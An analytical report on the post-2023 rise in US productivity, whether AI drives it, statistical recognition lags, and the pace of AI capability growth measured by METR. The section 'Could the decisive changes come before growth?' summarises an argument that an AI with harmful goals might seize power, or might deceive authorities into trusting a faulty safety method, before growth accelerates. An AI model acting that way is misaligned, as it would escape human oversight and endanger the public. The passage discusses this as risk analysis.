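Analysts also test more than once. If the trend never changed, ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping years are not independent, so the chance would be lower but still well above 5 percent.

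Kahn and Rich's results show the same trade-off. Adding pay and consumption to a model that used only productivity and hours helped it detect the revival of the 1990s, but also produced more false alarms. The estimated probability of a return to high growth reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992, but fell to 10 percent or less for all three dates once later data were included. The 1992 signal came at about the time Greenspan first told his colleagues that the productivity trend might have shifted.

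An analyst who announced a revival whenever the probability passed 50 percent would have been wrong three times before the real revival. A threshold of 90 percent would have avoided all three mistakes and still caught the real revival with data through early 1999. But it would not have helped in November 2006, when the model assigned a high probability to nothing having changed.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When the Fed held off raising interest rates in the late 1990s, it could have changed course at its next meeting if the evidence had weakened. A government has more reason to wait for stronger evidence before it commits to decades of spending that depends on faster growth.

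## The rise in US productivity since 2023

US labor productivity has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since early 2023, a percentage point faster than from 2005 to 2022, and many people credit artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, the data give some support to the view that trend growth has risen, but much less to the view that AI is the main reason.

### The latest figures

The December 2026 revision raised third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. Economists had expected 4.5 percent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026). Growth over the past four quarters, a steadier measure, rose from the 2.1 percent first reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

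Even that figure depends heavily on the third quarter of 2025. Productivity grew at a rate of 2.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem 2026), a May speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, gives rates of 1.6 and 0.8 percent for the two quarters before that. If BLS eventually lowers the third-quarter figure by 1.7 points, about the average size of past revisions, growth over the year will drop to about 2.0 percent.

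Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019) and 2.2 percent since 1947. Recent growth is fast by the standards of the 2010s but ordinary for the postwar period as a whole. Over the latest year, productivity rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations, the group Greenspan preferred to watch, but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

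The San Francisco Fed economist Huiyu Li uses the slightly broader business sector and also estimates total factor productivity (TFP). The figures in the table come from Li's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) | TFP growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

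### Has trend growth risen?

The rise is borderline in a simple significance test. If the old trend was 1.5 percent and a shift began in early 2023, growth has averaged 1 point above trend for three and a quarter years. To be significant at the 5 percent level, that gap must exceed 0.9 points if the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, or 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the rise is significant only with the lower noise. The same is true when the period starts in late 2019, because growth since then has been 0.8 points above the previous cycle and the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.9 points.

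The test is also too generous for the period since 2023. Analysts picked that starting date after seeing the data, and growth had been weak during the pandemic. A forecaster who updated as slowly as forecasters did in the 1990s would by now have raised a growth estimate of 1.5 percent to only about 1.8 percent.

In May 2026, Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster of the San Francisco Fed published results from a regime-switching model similar to Kahn and Rich's. They ran the model once with labor productivity and once with TFP, using data through the end of 2025. The estimated probability that the economy was in a high-growth period was 57 percent with labor productivity but only 21 percent with TFP.

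The two results differ mainly because of investment. If a company doubles the number of servers per employee and output per hour rises by 5 percent, labor productivity rises by the full 5 percent. TFP rises only if the gain is larger than the extra servers would normally bring. The TFP series also excludes gains from people working harder or equipment running more hours a week, as the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* explains. Businesses have invested heavily in data centers and other AI equipment, so labor productivity has grown faster than TFP since 2022.

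Abdelrahman and Foerster find some encouragement in the 1990s, because labor productivity also began to pull ahead of TFP around mid-1996 and the revival turned out to be real. But this is one precedent, and Kahn and Rich's model gave three false signals of high growth before that revival.

Staff at the St. Louis Fed applied Kahn and Rich's method to data through the first quarter of 2026 and estimated a probability of 25 percent. Musalem cites this result and describes the odds as much lower than a coin flip, which is true of two of these three estimates. All three predate the strong third quarter of 2026. They also depend on data that BEA and BLS will revise. Kahn and Rich's November 2006 result, which was confident but mistaken, also relied on data that were later revised.

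### How fewer jobs raise measured productivity

When BLS lowers its count of jobs, it also lowers its estimate of hours worked. BEA estimates output mainly from other data, so output stays about the same and output per hour goes up.

The corrections for March 2024 and March 2025 lowered the job count by about 0.4 and 0.5 percent. If output and hours per job did not change, the two corrections together raised the level of productivity by about 0.9 percent. Spread over early 2023 to mid-2026, that adds almost 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is more than a quarter of the acceleration.

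If the jobs never existed, the corrections made the productivity figures more accurate. But if Dean Baker is right that some of them were real jobs held by immigrants, GDP includes those workers' output while the figures for hours leave out their work, so measured productivity growth is too high. The error would be at most about 0.3 percentage points a year, so most of the acceleration would remain.

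### Is AI the cause?

Productivity growth picked up before most firms were using generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff study (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), concludes that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far and that the pickup probably reflects earlier developments. Its analysis, mostly done in June 2026, found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The researchers expect AI to have large and lasting effects in time.

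An earlier wave of automation is one alternative explanation. The Associated Press article *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that Joe Brusuelas, chief economist of the consulting firm RSM, attributes the gains of 2025 to equipment that companies bought when they couldn't find enough workers during and after the pandemic. Musalem also thinks automation of many kinds was probably a major source of the gains, and that AI is one plausible contributor.

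In October 2026, news reports such as International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) drew on Li's research to suggest that AI might not be the main reason for the rise. She calculates that investment and heavier use of labor and equipment have added 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2023, nearly twice as much as from 2005 to 2022. They account for roughly 0.6 points of the 1-point acceleration. TFP accounts for about 0.2 points, and the rest comes from changes in the skills and experience of the workforce.

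A technological revival can still be under way when investment contributes much of the growth, since investment also accounted for more than half of the acceleration of the 1990s. Some of today's investment is in AI equipment, so AI may be raising productivity growth because companies are building data centers, even if it has not yet made most other businesses more efficient. The clearer difference from the 1990s is in TFP, which grew by 2 percent a year then and has grown by 0.7 percent since 2023.

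If AI use caused the acceleration, the acceleration should be concentrated in the industries that use AI most. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019. Census Bureau surveys show the highest use of AI in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these four, only professional services contributed more than before.

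### Did firms let go of surplus workers?

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a different explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, and later cut hours while output kept growing at its usual pace. This would raise output per hour without any new technology.

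Luck tested this across industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 had the sharpest slowdown in hours after 2022. He also tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and none predicted where hours slowed or where productivity accelerated. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, so they cannot show any effect of more recent AI use.

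Luck also finds that growth in the capital stock has slowed. This can be consistent with Li's finding that investment added more to productivity, because productivity depends on capital per hour worked. For example, if growth in capital slows from 3 to 2.7 percent a year while growth in hours slows from 1.5 to 0.2 percent, growth in capital per hour rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. In that case, part of what Li attributes to investment comes from slower growth in hours.

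Luck contrasts the current period with the late 1990s, when output grew by about 5 percent a year, above its usual 3 percent. Since late 2019, nonfarm business output has grown by 2.7 percent a year. He overstates the contrast in one respect by describing hours as falling, when BLS data show they rose 0.2 percent over the latest year.

Firms can let go of surplus workers only once, so this explanation implies that productivity growth will soon slow. If growth stays near 2.5 percent through 2027, a surplus that built up in 2021 will no longer convincingly explain it.

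### Evidence of gains from AI

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. Its output per worker has grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, compared with 1.2 percent for the economy.

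These figures are less striking as a ratio, because productivity in the information sector grew about 6.3 times as fast as in the whole economy both over the latest year and on average since 2010. Growth therefore rose in the same proportion in both, which could happen if something other than AI had lifted them. One year is also a short period for such a volatile sector, and new data centers can raise output per worker by adding equipment. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, although its fast growth has made it more important to the economy than that share implies.

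Studies of individual firms give more direct evidence. An August 2026 working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues, summarized by the technology think tank ITIF, compared firms by how much they had increased the share of AI specialists on their staff. In firms where that increase was one standard deviation larger, sales per worker grew 6.2 points more on average from 2018 to 2024, or about 1 point more a year.

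This correlation may exist because well-run firms hire more AI specialists and also grow faster for other reasons. Some firms may also have taken sales from competitors, which would not raise productivity in the economy as a whole. Musalem adds that when one industry becomes more efficient and its prices fall, workers and money often move to industries where productivity grows slowly, which limits the gain for the whole economy.

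### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, who studied the returns to computers in the 1990s, believes the United States has entered a "harvest phase," in which earlier investment in AI is beginning to raise measured output. His argument relies on the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

To benefit from a new technology, firms also have to train staff, redesign jobs and change how they work. These efforts are a form of investment, but statisticians mostly don't count what they create as output:

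measured output = total output − uncounted investment

Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year. For one year, it moves ten of them from their usual work to reorganizing the business around AI. Measured output drops to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the ten employees have created new methods worth about $1 million, so total output, including those methods, has not changed.

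The next year they return to their usual work, and the new methods raise output to $10.5 million. Measured productivity jumps by 17 percent, although the company is only 5 percent more productive than it was at the start. The measured gain is too large because the previous year's output figure left out the investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. Measured TFP is too high in the later phase because the extra output is the return on an investment that was not counted as an input.

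Official figures understate productivity growth across the whole economy when uncounted investment is growing faster than total output, and overstate it when that investment is growing more slowly. Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution, whom Wiseman quotes, describes firms as still near the beginning of this investment, with managers who have yet to learn how to use AI and staff who need training. If he is right, much of the uncounted investment is still to come, and the figures may be understating productivity gains.

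The TFP data also fit poorly with a harvest, which should raise TFP growth well above normal. So far, growth is only 0.2 percentage points higher than it was from 2005 to 2022. Brynjolfsson could reply that some firms are harvesting while others are still investing, so the two effects partly cancel out. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test with national data, because weak growth can be attributed to investment and strong growth to harvest. Better evidence would be productivity that dips and later surges at individual firms, with earlier adopters of AI going through both stages earlier.

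### A budget forecast that includes AI

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added an adjustment for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time, according to CSIS. CBO uses its economic forecast to project federal tax revenue. Under CBO's rule of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower than forecast every year, federal deficits increase by about $300 billion over ten years.

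Luck estimates that the government could have to borrow $2.2 trillion more over a decade if the part of the acceleration that came from slower growth in hours proves temporary, or $1.1 trillion more if only half of that part disappears. By CBO's rule of thumb, $2.2 trillion corresponds to overestimating productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Luck does not give the size of CBO's adjustment, so he has not shown that the official forecast could be wrong by that much because of AI. His warning applies more clearly to anyone who assumes that growth will continue at its recent pace.

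### Warsh's bet

Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI could allow lower interest rates. He said policymakers would "have to make a bet" on whether the economy was becoming much more productive, because the gains might not yet appear in the statistics (quoted in Market Realist, *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*). His model was Alan Greenspan, who he said had relied on "anecdotes and rather esoteric data" (*Trump's Fed chair pick argues there's one key reason to lower rates*, 2026).

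Warsh has a point about timing. Economists took four to nine years to accept past shifts in productivity growth, and a central bank that waited that long could keep interest rates too high for years. In the late 1990s, the Fed held off on raising rates without waiting to be sure about productivity.

But Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, pointed out in remarks that Wiseman reports that holding off is different from cutting. Musalem adds that the Fed's interest rate in those years was more than 3 percentage points above inflation, a much wider gap than in May 2026.

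Greenspan's method of inferring productivity growth from pay and prices also gives a weaker result now. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in nonfarm business rose by 4.2 percent, but by only 0.7 percent after inflation, which implies that consumer prices rose by about 3.5 percent. Subtracting price growth from pay growth gives less than 1 point of productivity growth, and the method implies more only if profit margins rose. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations did rise, by 18.7 percent.

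Another objection, which the Fed acted on in 1999 and 2000, is that a productivity boom can raise demand before it raises supply. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, argued in February that businesses would borrow to invest in AI and that households would save less because they expected higher pay. Musalem points out that AI companies' share prices and spending on data centers have already risen in anticipation of gains that the productivity data do not yet clearly show.

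Simulations at the New York Fed suggest that a productivity boom's effect on inflation depends on how quickly people notice the boom. The bank's president, John Williams, who also coauthored the study by Edge and colleagues, reports the results in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026). In the simulations, faster productivity growth holds inflation down for some time if businesses and households are slow to recognize it, but lowers inflation by less than a tenth of a percentage point if they recognize it at once. Few people expected a boom in the mid-1990s, but investors and the Fed's chair are talking about one today, so it may lower inflation less this time.

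Musalem would instead keep restraining inflation and lower rates later if productivity does bring inflation down. He repeated this position in August, according to Reuters' *Fed's Musalem argues against easy policy just to bolster productivity* (2026). His approach does not require the Fed to identify the productivity trend, because price data arrive every month. But if the boom is real and tariffs or energy prices keep inflation high, the Fed could restrain jobs and output for longer than necessary.

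Warsh became more cautious. At his confirmation hearing in April, he said the Fed needed better data first and should not base policy on gains that might never come, according to New Kerala's *Fed Nominee Warsh*. The Fed has not cut rates since he took over. By early December it had raised its target range by a quarter of a point, and Mutikani reported that economists expected another increase on December 9, to between 4 and 4.25 percent.

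### Looking beyond the official data

Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, began her career there in the mid-1990s and draws a different lesson from that time in *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026). She credits Greenspan with finding the right data, such as industry details and reports from executives, and using them to resolve contradictions in the official figures. Her colleagues visited factories and found that companies were rethinking production, with computers at the center. For example, truckers used satellite navigation to make fewer trips with empty trucks, and retailers kept less stock in warehouses.

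In February 2026, Daly found less sign of such changes from AI. Banks, for example, used it to review loan documents but had not redesigned how they made loans. She compared this to a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor and leaves everything else in place. In November she said the economy was in a technology-driven growth boom, but that AI's effect was not yet as large as enthusiasts had promised (Daly (2026), in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*).

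Reports from businesses can also mislead. Executives were telling Greenspan about productivity gains in 1992, about four years before the acceleration appears in revised data. Such reports may show that firms are changing how they work, but they can't show how much this adds to national productivity or when.

In July 2026 the Fed set up task forces to study these problems. One of them is assessing the economic effects of AI (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). Its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. Senator Warnock's office objected that all three had financial ties to the AI industry (*Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). The economist Ethan Harris called them "true believers" (*My Warsh decoder ring*). Their ties are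 a reason to check the task force's conclusions against work by the Fed's own economists, who have so far found only small effects.

Another task force is looking for more accurate and timely data. The economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy and the former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon lead it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources* (2026). Axios' *A different way to view the Fed* (2026) calls it the most interesting of Warsh's projects and prefers companies' real-time sales figures to government surveys, which it describes as dated. Sales figures could show a change in spending within days. To measure productivity, the Fed would also need equally prompt data on prices and hours worked. Even then, it would need several years of data to tell a new trend from a few good quarters.

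## What the delays mean for noticing an economic break caused by AI

Official data would take more than fifty years to confirm that AI had raised US productivity growth by half a percentage point a year, but one full quarter of data would be enough to confirm a 10-point increase. Whether such delays are acceptable depends on how fast AI changes during the wait, and on whether its most important effects would appear in the economy first.

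### Breaks of different sizes

The table applies the detection formula, 6.2 × (noise ÷ shift)², with yearly noise of 1.5 points.

| Lasting rise in productivity growth (percentage points a year) | Time needed to confirm it | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 years | Noise |
| 1.5 | 6.2 years | Noise |
| 3 | 1.6 years | Noise and revisions |
| 5 | 7 months | Publication and revisions |
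| 10 | Less than one quarter | Publication |

Publishing statistics sooner would hardly help with noticing the smallest break, because growth of 2 percent instead of 1.5 looks like an ordinary good year. It would help more with the largest break, because most of that delay is spent waiting for the figures to come out.

Suppose productivity growth jumps by 10 points on January 1. BLS measures growth by comparing the average level of output per hour in one quarter with the average in the quarter before. Because output per hour rises above its old trend gradually, first-quarter growth increases by only about 5 points. BLS publishes that figure around May 10. A single quarter has noise of about 3 points at an annual rate, so growth must be 4.9 points above the old trend to be statistically significant, and the chance of detecting the break in May is about even. The second-quarter figure, published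 in early August, includes the full jump, so even a break this large would take about seven months to confirm. A 5-point break would probably take until early November, when BLS publishes the third-quarter figure.

Revisions could further delay recognition of a break. An average revision of 1.7 points wouldn't hide a 10-point break, but the first GDP figure for late 2008 was off by 4.7 points, and an error that large could hide a 5-point break or make one appear where there was none.

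The formula also ignores temporary booms. In 2009 a rebound from the recession pushed early figures for productivity growth above 6 percent, about as high as they would be after a 5-point break. Anyone who saw such figures again would want to rule out another rebound, so even a large break would take time to recognize.

Unemployment might give an earlier signal if AI replaced many workers quickly. BLS publishes the rate monthly and revises it little, and the NBER committee took only four months to announce the February 2020 peak. But neither unemployment nor productivity would show that AI was the cause. Economists need industry data for that, and those data arrive later.

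### A break that builds up

The formula assumes that growth jumps to a new rate and stays there. AI might instead raise growth slightly at first and then by more each year. In the next example, the extra growth starts at half a percentage point and doubles every year.

| Year | Extra growth that year (points) | Average extra growth so far | Average needed for an 80 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
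| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

The test is likely to detect the change after four years, and BLS would publish the last of the figures early in the fifth. During that fifth year, growth would rise by more than it had in the previous four years combined. A test that gave more weight to recent years could detect the change somewhat sooner, but it would also react more to noise.

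### How far AI advances during the wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

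| Wait | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First productivity figure after a quarter ends | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Average announcement of a recession's start | 7.3 | 2 | 4 times |
| Average announcement of a recession's end | 15.2 | 4.2 | 19 times |
| Three years of data on a new trend | 36 | 10 | About 1,000 times |

Ten doublings from 27 hours would give tasks that take a person about 14 years of full-time work, though the trend may well slow before then. Economists took at least four years to accept each of the past three shifts in productivity growth, so even if AI improved at half its recent pace, they would be confirming the effects of systems that companies had long since replaced.

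The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. With doubling times in that range, three years would contain between nine and eleven doublings. The horizons were less certain, and could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times contained a systematic error.

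### Task length is not economic output

A model that can do a 27-hour task half the time doesn't do half of a company's 27-hour tasks, because somebody has to find the failures and many jobs have no automatic check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models perform substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when an algorithm grades it.

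The November update included some tasks of this kind. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to train them this way to choose a research direction, because success may take months to judge.

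In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's tasks with data from work inside AI companies. Naam found that for tasks completed 80 percent of the time, the projected length was 33 times the length OpenAI's models handled in the company's own work. For Google, the ratio was 41.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, the ability to do real work would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half, which is short compared with the delays in recognizing a productivity trend. But Naam says the gap is growing. If so, that ability is improving more slowly than the benchmark suggests, and official data have more time to catch up.

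### Work that GDP counts at cost

Some of the gains from AI might not enter GDP when they occur. Software and research that a firm produces for its own use, called "own-account" investment, have no market price because nobody buys them. BEA's *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (2014) explains that the agency values purchased research at market prices but own-account research at the sum of its production costs. Since 2018 BEA has also included a return on the capital used in own-account research and software, but the estimate still depends on the work's inputs rather than its output.

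Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion a year on salaries and computing to develop its next model. The following year, AI agents do much of the programming, and the company makes twice as much progress for the same $1 billion. BEA would still record about $1 billion of investment. If the company instead spent half as much to make the same progress as before, recorded investment would fall by half.

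To correct this and show the doubling, the price index would have to fall by half. An index that follows programmers' pay won't fall when programmers get more done. Dale Jorgenson argued in 2001 that BEA's indexes for custom and own-account software gave a distorted picture because they relied partly on programmers' wages.

METR looked for such gains directly by having staff work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They thought 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Faster research could show up in GDP only later, when Anthropic sold better models or its customers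 produced more with them.

METR published its findings a week after the visit ended, much sooner than BEA could publish even a first GDP estimate for the period. But outsiders can't fully check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Direct evaluation also has a recognition lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgment appeared almost four months after July 15, about the time it takes for the time horizon to double.

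Counting research at cost can also overstate growth. If AI companies tripled their research spending and learned nothing from the extra work, recorded investment would still rise. The amount of such investment also limits how much this method can understate growth. All software, research and artistic originals, including those that firms buy, made up about 5.8 percent of GDP in 2020. If half of that was own-account work and its true output doubled in a year at the same cost, measured GDP growth would be too low by about 3 percentage points. That would be a serious error, but doubling output across all own-account work would take far more than a few very productive AI companies.

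### Adding AI to the accounts

GDP statistics also have no separate entry for AI. Federal Reserve Board economists quoted by Axios say this makes it hard to measure how much AI investment has added to growth. Much of the AI equipment is imported. When a company installs $10 million of imported servers, BEA adds $10 million to investment and subtracts $10 million as imports, so the purchase itself leaves GDP unchanged.

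BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the agency would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, covering activities such as building data centers and developing algorithms. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes the satellite accounts that BEA already uses to track activities that cross industry lines, such as outdoor recreation. A satellite account for AI could show how large the industry is. But because these accounts follow the same methods as the main statistics, it would probably still value the research that companies do for their own use at what it costs them.

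Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* that the US AI sector contributed about $250 billion to GDP in 2025, less than 1 percent of the total. They calculate that its quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600 percent a year. Better algorithms contributed more to this growth than new data centers or more efficient chips. At that rate, output is 27 times as large after a year, but users may not find it 27 times as valuable. How much of the increase belongs in real GDP depends on the price index, as it did with computer chips in the 1990s.

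Definitions change slowly. BEA (2026) plans to start in 2028 to count data that firms use for more than a year as an asset. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, by BEA economist Santiago Calderón (2026), already provides experimental estimates, going back to 1997, of data and databases that firms produce for themselves. As with software in 1999, a change that covers so many earlier years may raise measured growth both before and after a possible break without making the break much clearer.

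*Counting AI*, a Brookings proposal, calls for an index that combines surveys with usage data from AI providers. Such an index could show where AI use is spreading well before the productivity data do. But it would measure use, and firms can use a tool heavily without producing more.

### Could the decisive changes come before growth?

Even perfect and immediate GDP data might come too late to be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the most important date is the "point of no return," when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this point would probably come before world economic growth speeds up.

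He starts by noting that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities. They might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow, so there is no particular reason to expect them together. He then argues that growth could come second. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, while a political faction might gladly pay $1 million a day for a single very capable adviser. Companies also have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, which can take years. Seizing political or military power can be quicker. An AI system with harmful goals might not even need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked.

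In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, new inventions take several years to spread, and AI research accelerates sharply before they do. He imagines world growth jumping from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no years of moderately fast growth, such as 30 percent, for statisticians to notice.

His historical example is European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but in the estimates he uses, world output was still roughly on its old trend. Growth became much faster only around 1850. He acknowledges the analogy is far from perfect.

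A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to the essay that population figures suggest growth was already picking up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the leading countries would be a better guide than world GDP, but thought most of his argument still held. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported him, pointing out that new technologies have often reduced growth at first because adopting them is costly, much as in the J-curve.

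The most important disagreement is with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier technologies. They would then have months or years to deploy each generation before a much better one arrived.

Events since 2020 support part of Kokotajlo's case. AI capabilities have risen quickly, yet Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026. If a product takes a year to spread and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models will handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of that year. Capabilities can therefore advance well before economic growth accelerates, but this doesn't show that a point of no return would arrive in between. Kokotajlo says that it could also come years after growth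 accelerates.

Christiano has described a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. If the United States grew at anything like that rate, BEA's figures would show it within two or three quarters, leaving years to respond. In Kokotajlo's scenarios, by contrast, even publishing GDP the next day wouldn't help. Faster statistics would be most useful if AI's effects were smaller than Christiano describes but still appeared in growth before anything irreversible happened.

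### If AI spreads over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will behave much like earlier technologies. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, say that its transformative effects will unfold "over decades". On this view, a delay of five years in recognizing a thirty-year change would be tolerable, because most of the change would still lie ahead. Narayanan recommends that governments make institutions more resilient and help AI spread.

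Electricity is the usual precedent. Daly notes that the productivity gains of the 1920s came nearly a century after the work of Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry. Edison's commercial lighting came in 1879, and motors that drove individual machines began to spread in the 1900s. Builders had to extend the grid, and firms had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers.

The comparison gives very different dates depending on the starting point. Daly places AI's foundations between the 1930s and the 1950s, so a delay of 90 to 100 years would bring large gains between the 2020s and the 2050s. If ChatGPT in 2022 is equivalent to Edison's lighting, the gains would come in the 2060s. AI needed less new infrastructure to reach its users than electricity did, since anyone could try ChatGPT as soon as it came out. But firms still have to reorganize their work, and Daly found little sign in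 early 2026 that they had.

If AI spreads slowly through the economy, a delay in recognizing its effects is less dangerous but also longer. If AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for thirty years, output per hour would end up 16 percent higher, yet the simple test would probably not have confirmed the change by then. Meanwhile, governments would have to make decisions that depended on whether growth had changed. By CBO's rule of thumb, if productivity growth differs from the forecast by half a point a year for ten years, federal deficits change by about $1.5 trillion.

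### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) proposes checking economic data for early signs of a "singularity," a large and lasting acceleration of growth driven by information technology. If one were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital's share of income should be rising toward 100 percent because machines would do more and more of the work, and the prices of capital goods should be falling faster.

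In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. According to a summary of the paper, that means not before 2100. Futurism reported that two of the seven indicators pointed toward a singularity. Productivity growth, probably the most direct of the seven, was slowing.

Nordhaus's tests were a useful check on claims that computers had already transformed the economy, but they are weaker evidence about the future. They use the same delayed productivity and income data as other studies, and extending a slow trend to 2100 assumes that no sudden change interrupts it. In the example of extra growth that doubles every year, the productivity test would have shown little in the first two years. Productivity growth has risen since 2023, so that indicator looks somewhat better than when Nordhaus wrote, but TFP growth has barely changed.

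### Early signs and false alarms

If official data may come too late, governments will sometimes have to act on weaker evidence. How weak depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. A simple rule is to act when

probability of a real break > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of missing a real break)

The threshold is 10 percent if missing a break would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two would be equally harmful. The three recent estimates of the probability that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth were 21, 25 and 57 percent. All three exceed 10 percent, but only one exceeds 50 percent. These estimates concern an ordinary productivity revival, which is much smaller than the breaks that worry Kokotajlo.

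Early signs have often been misleading. Kahn and Rich's model showed false revivals, and the Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 2024. Technical progress can mislead people for longer. Someone in the 1970s who took better computers as proof of an imminent productivity boom would have been wrong for about twenty years.

Greenspan's decision to wait in 1996 and 1997 worked partly because he could check it against inflation. Consumer price inflation fell from above 3 percent in late 1996 to 1.7 percent at the end of 1997, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy*. The article warns that copying his patience now risks repeating the Fed's mistake of 2021, when it treated rising inflation as temporary and inflation later reached 9.1 percent. Inflation was already 4.2 percent in the year to May 2026.

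Cheap, easily reversed measures need much less evidence than large, lasting ones. Independent evaluators inside AI companies, regular data on the tasks AI completes in real work, and companies' payroll or sales figures cost little compared with a mistaken ten-year budget. Congress could also agree in advance on payments that would begin if unemployment rose quickly, as Sahm proposed for recessions, and could stop them if the rise proved temporary.

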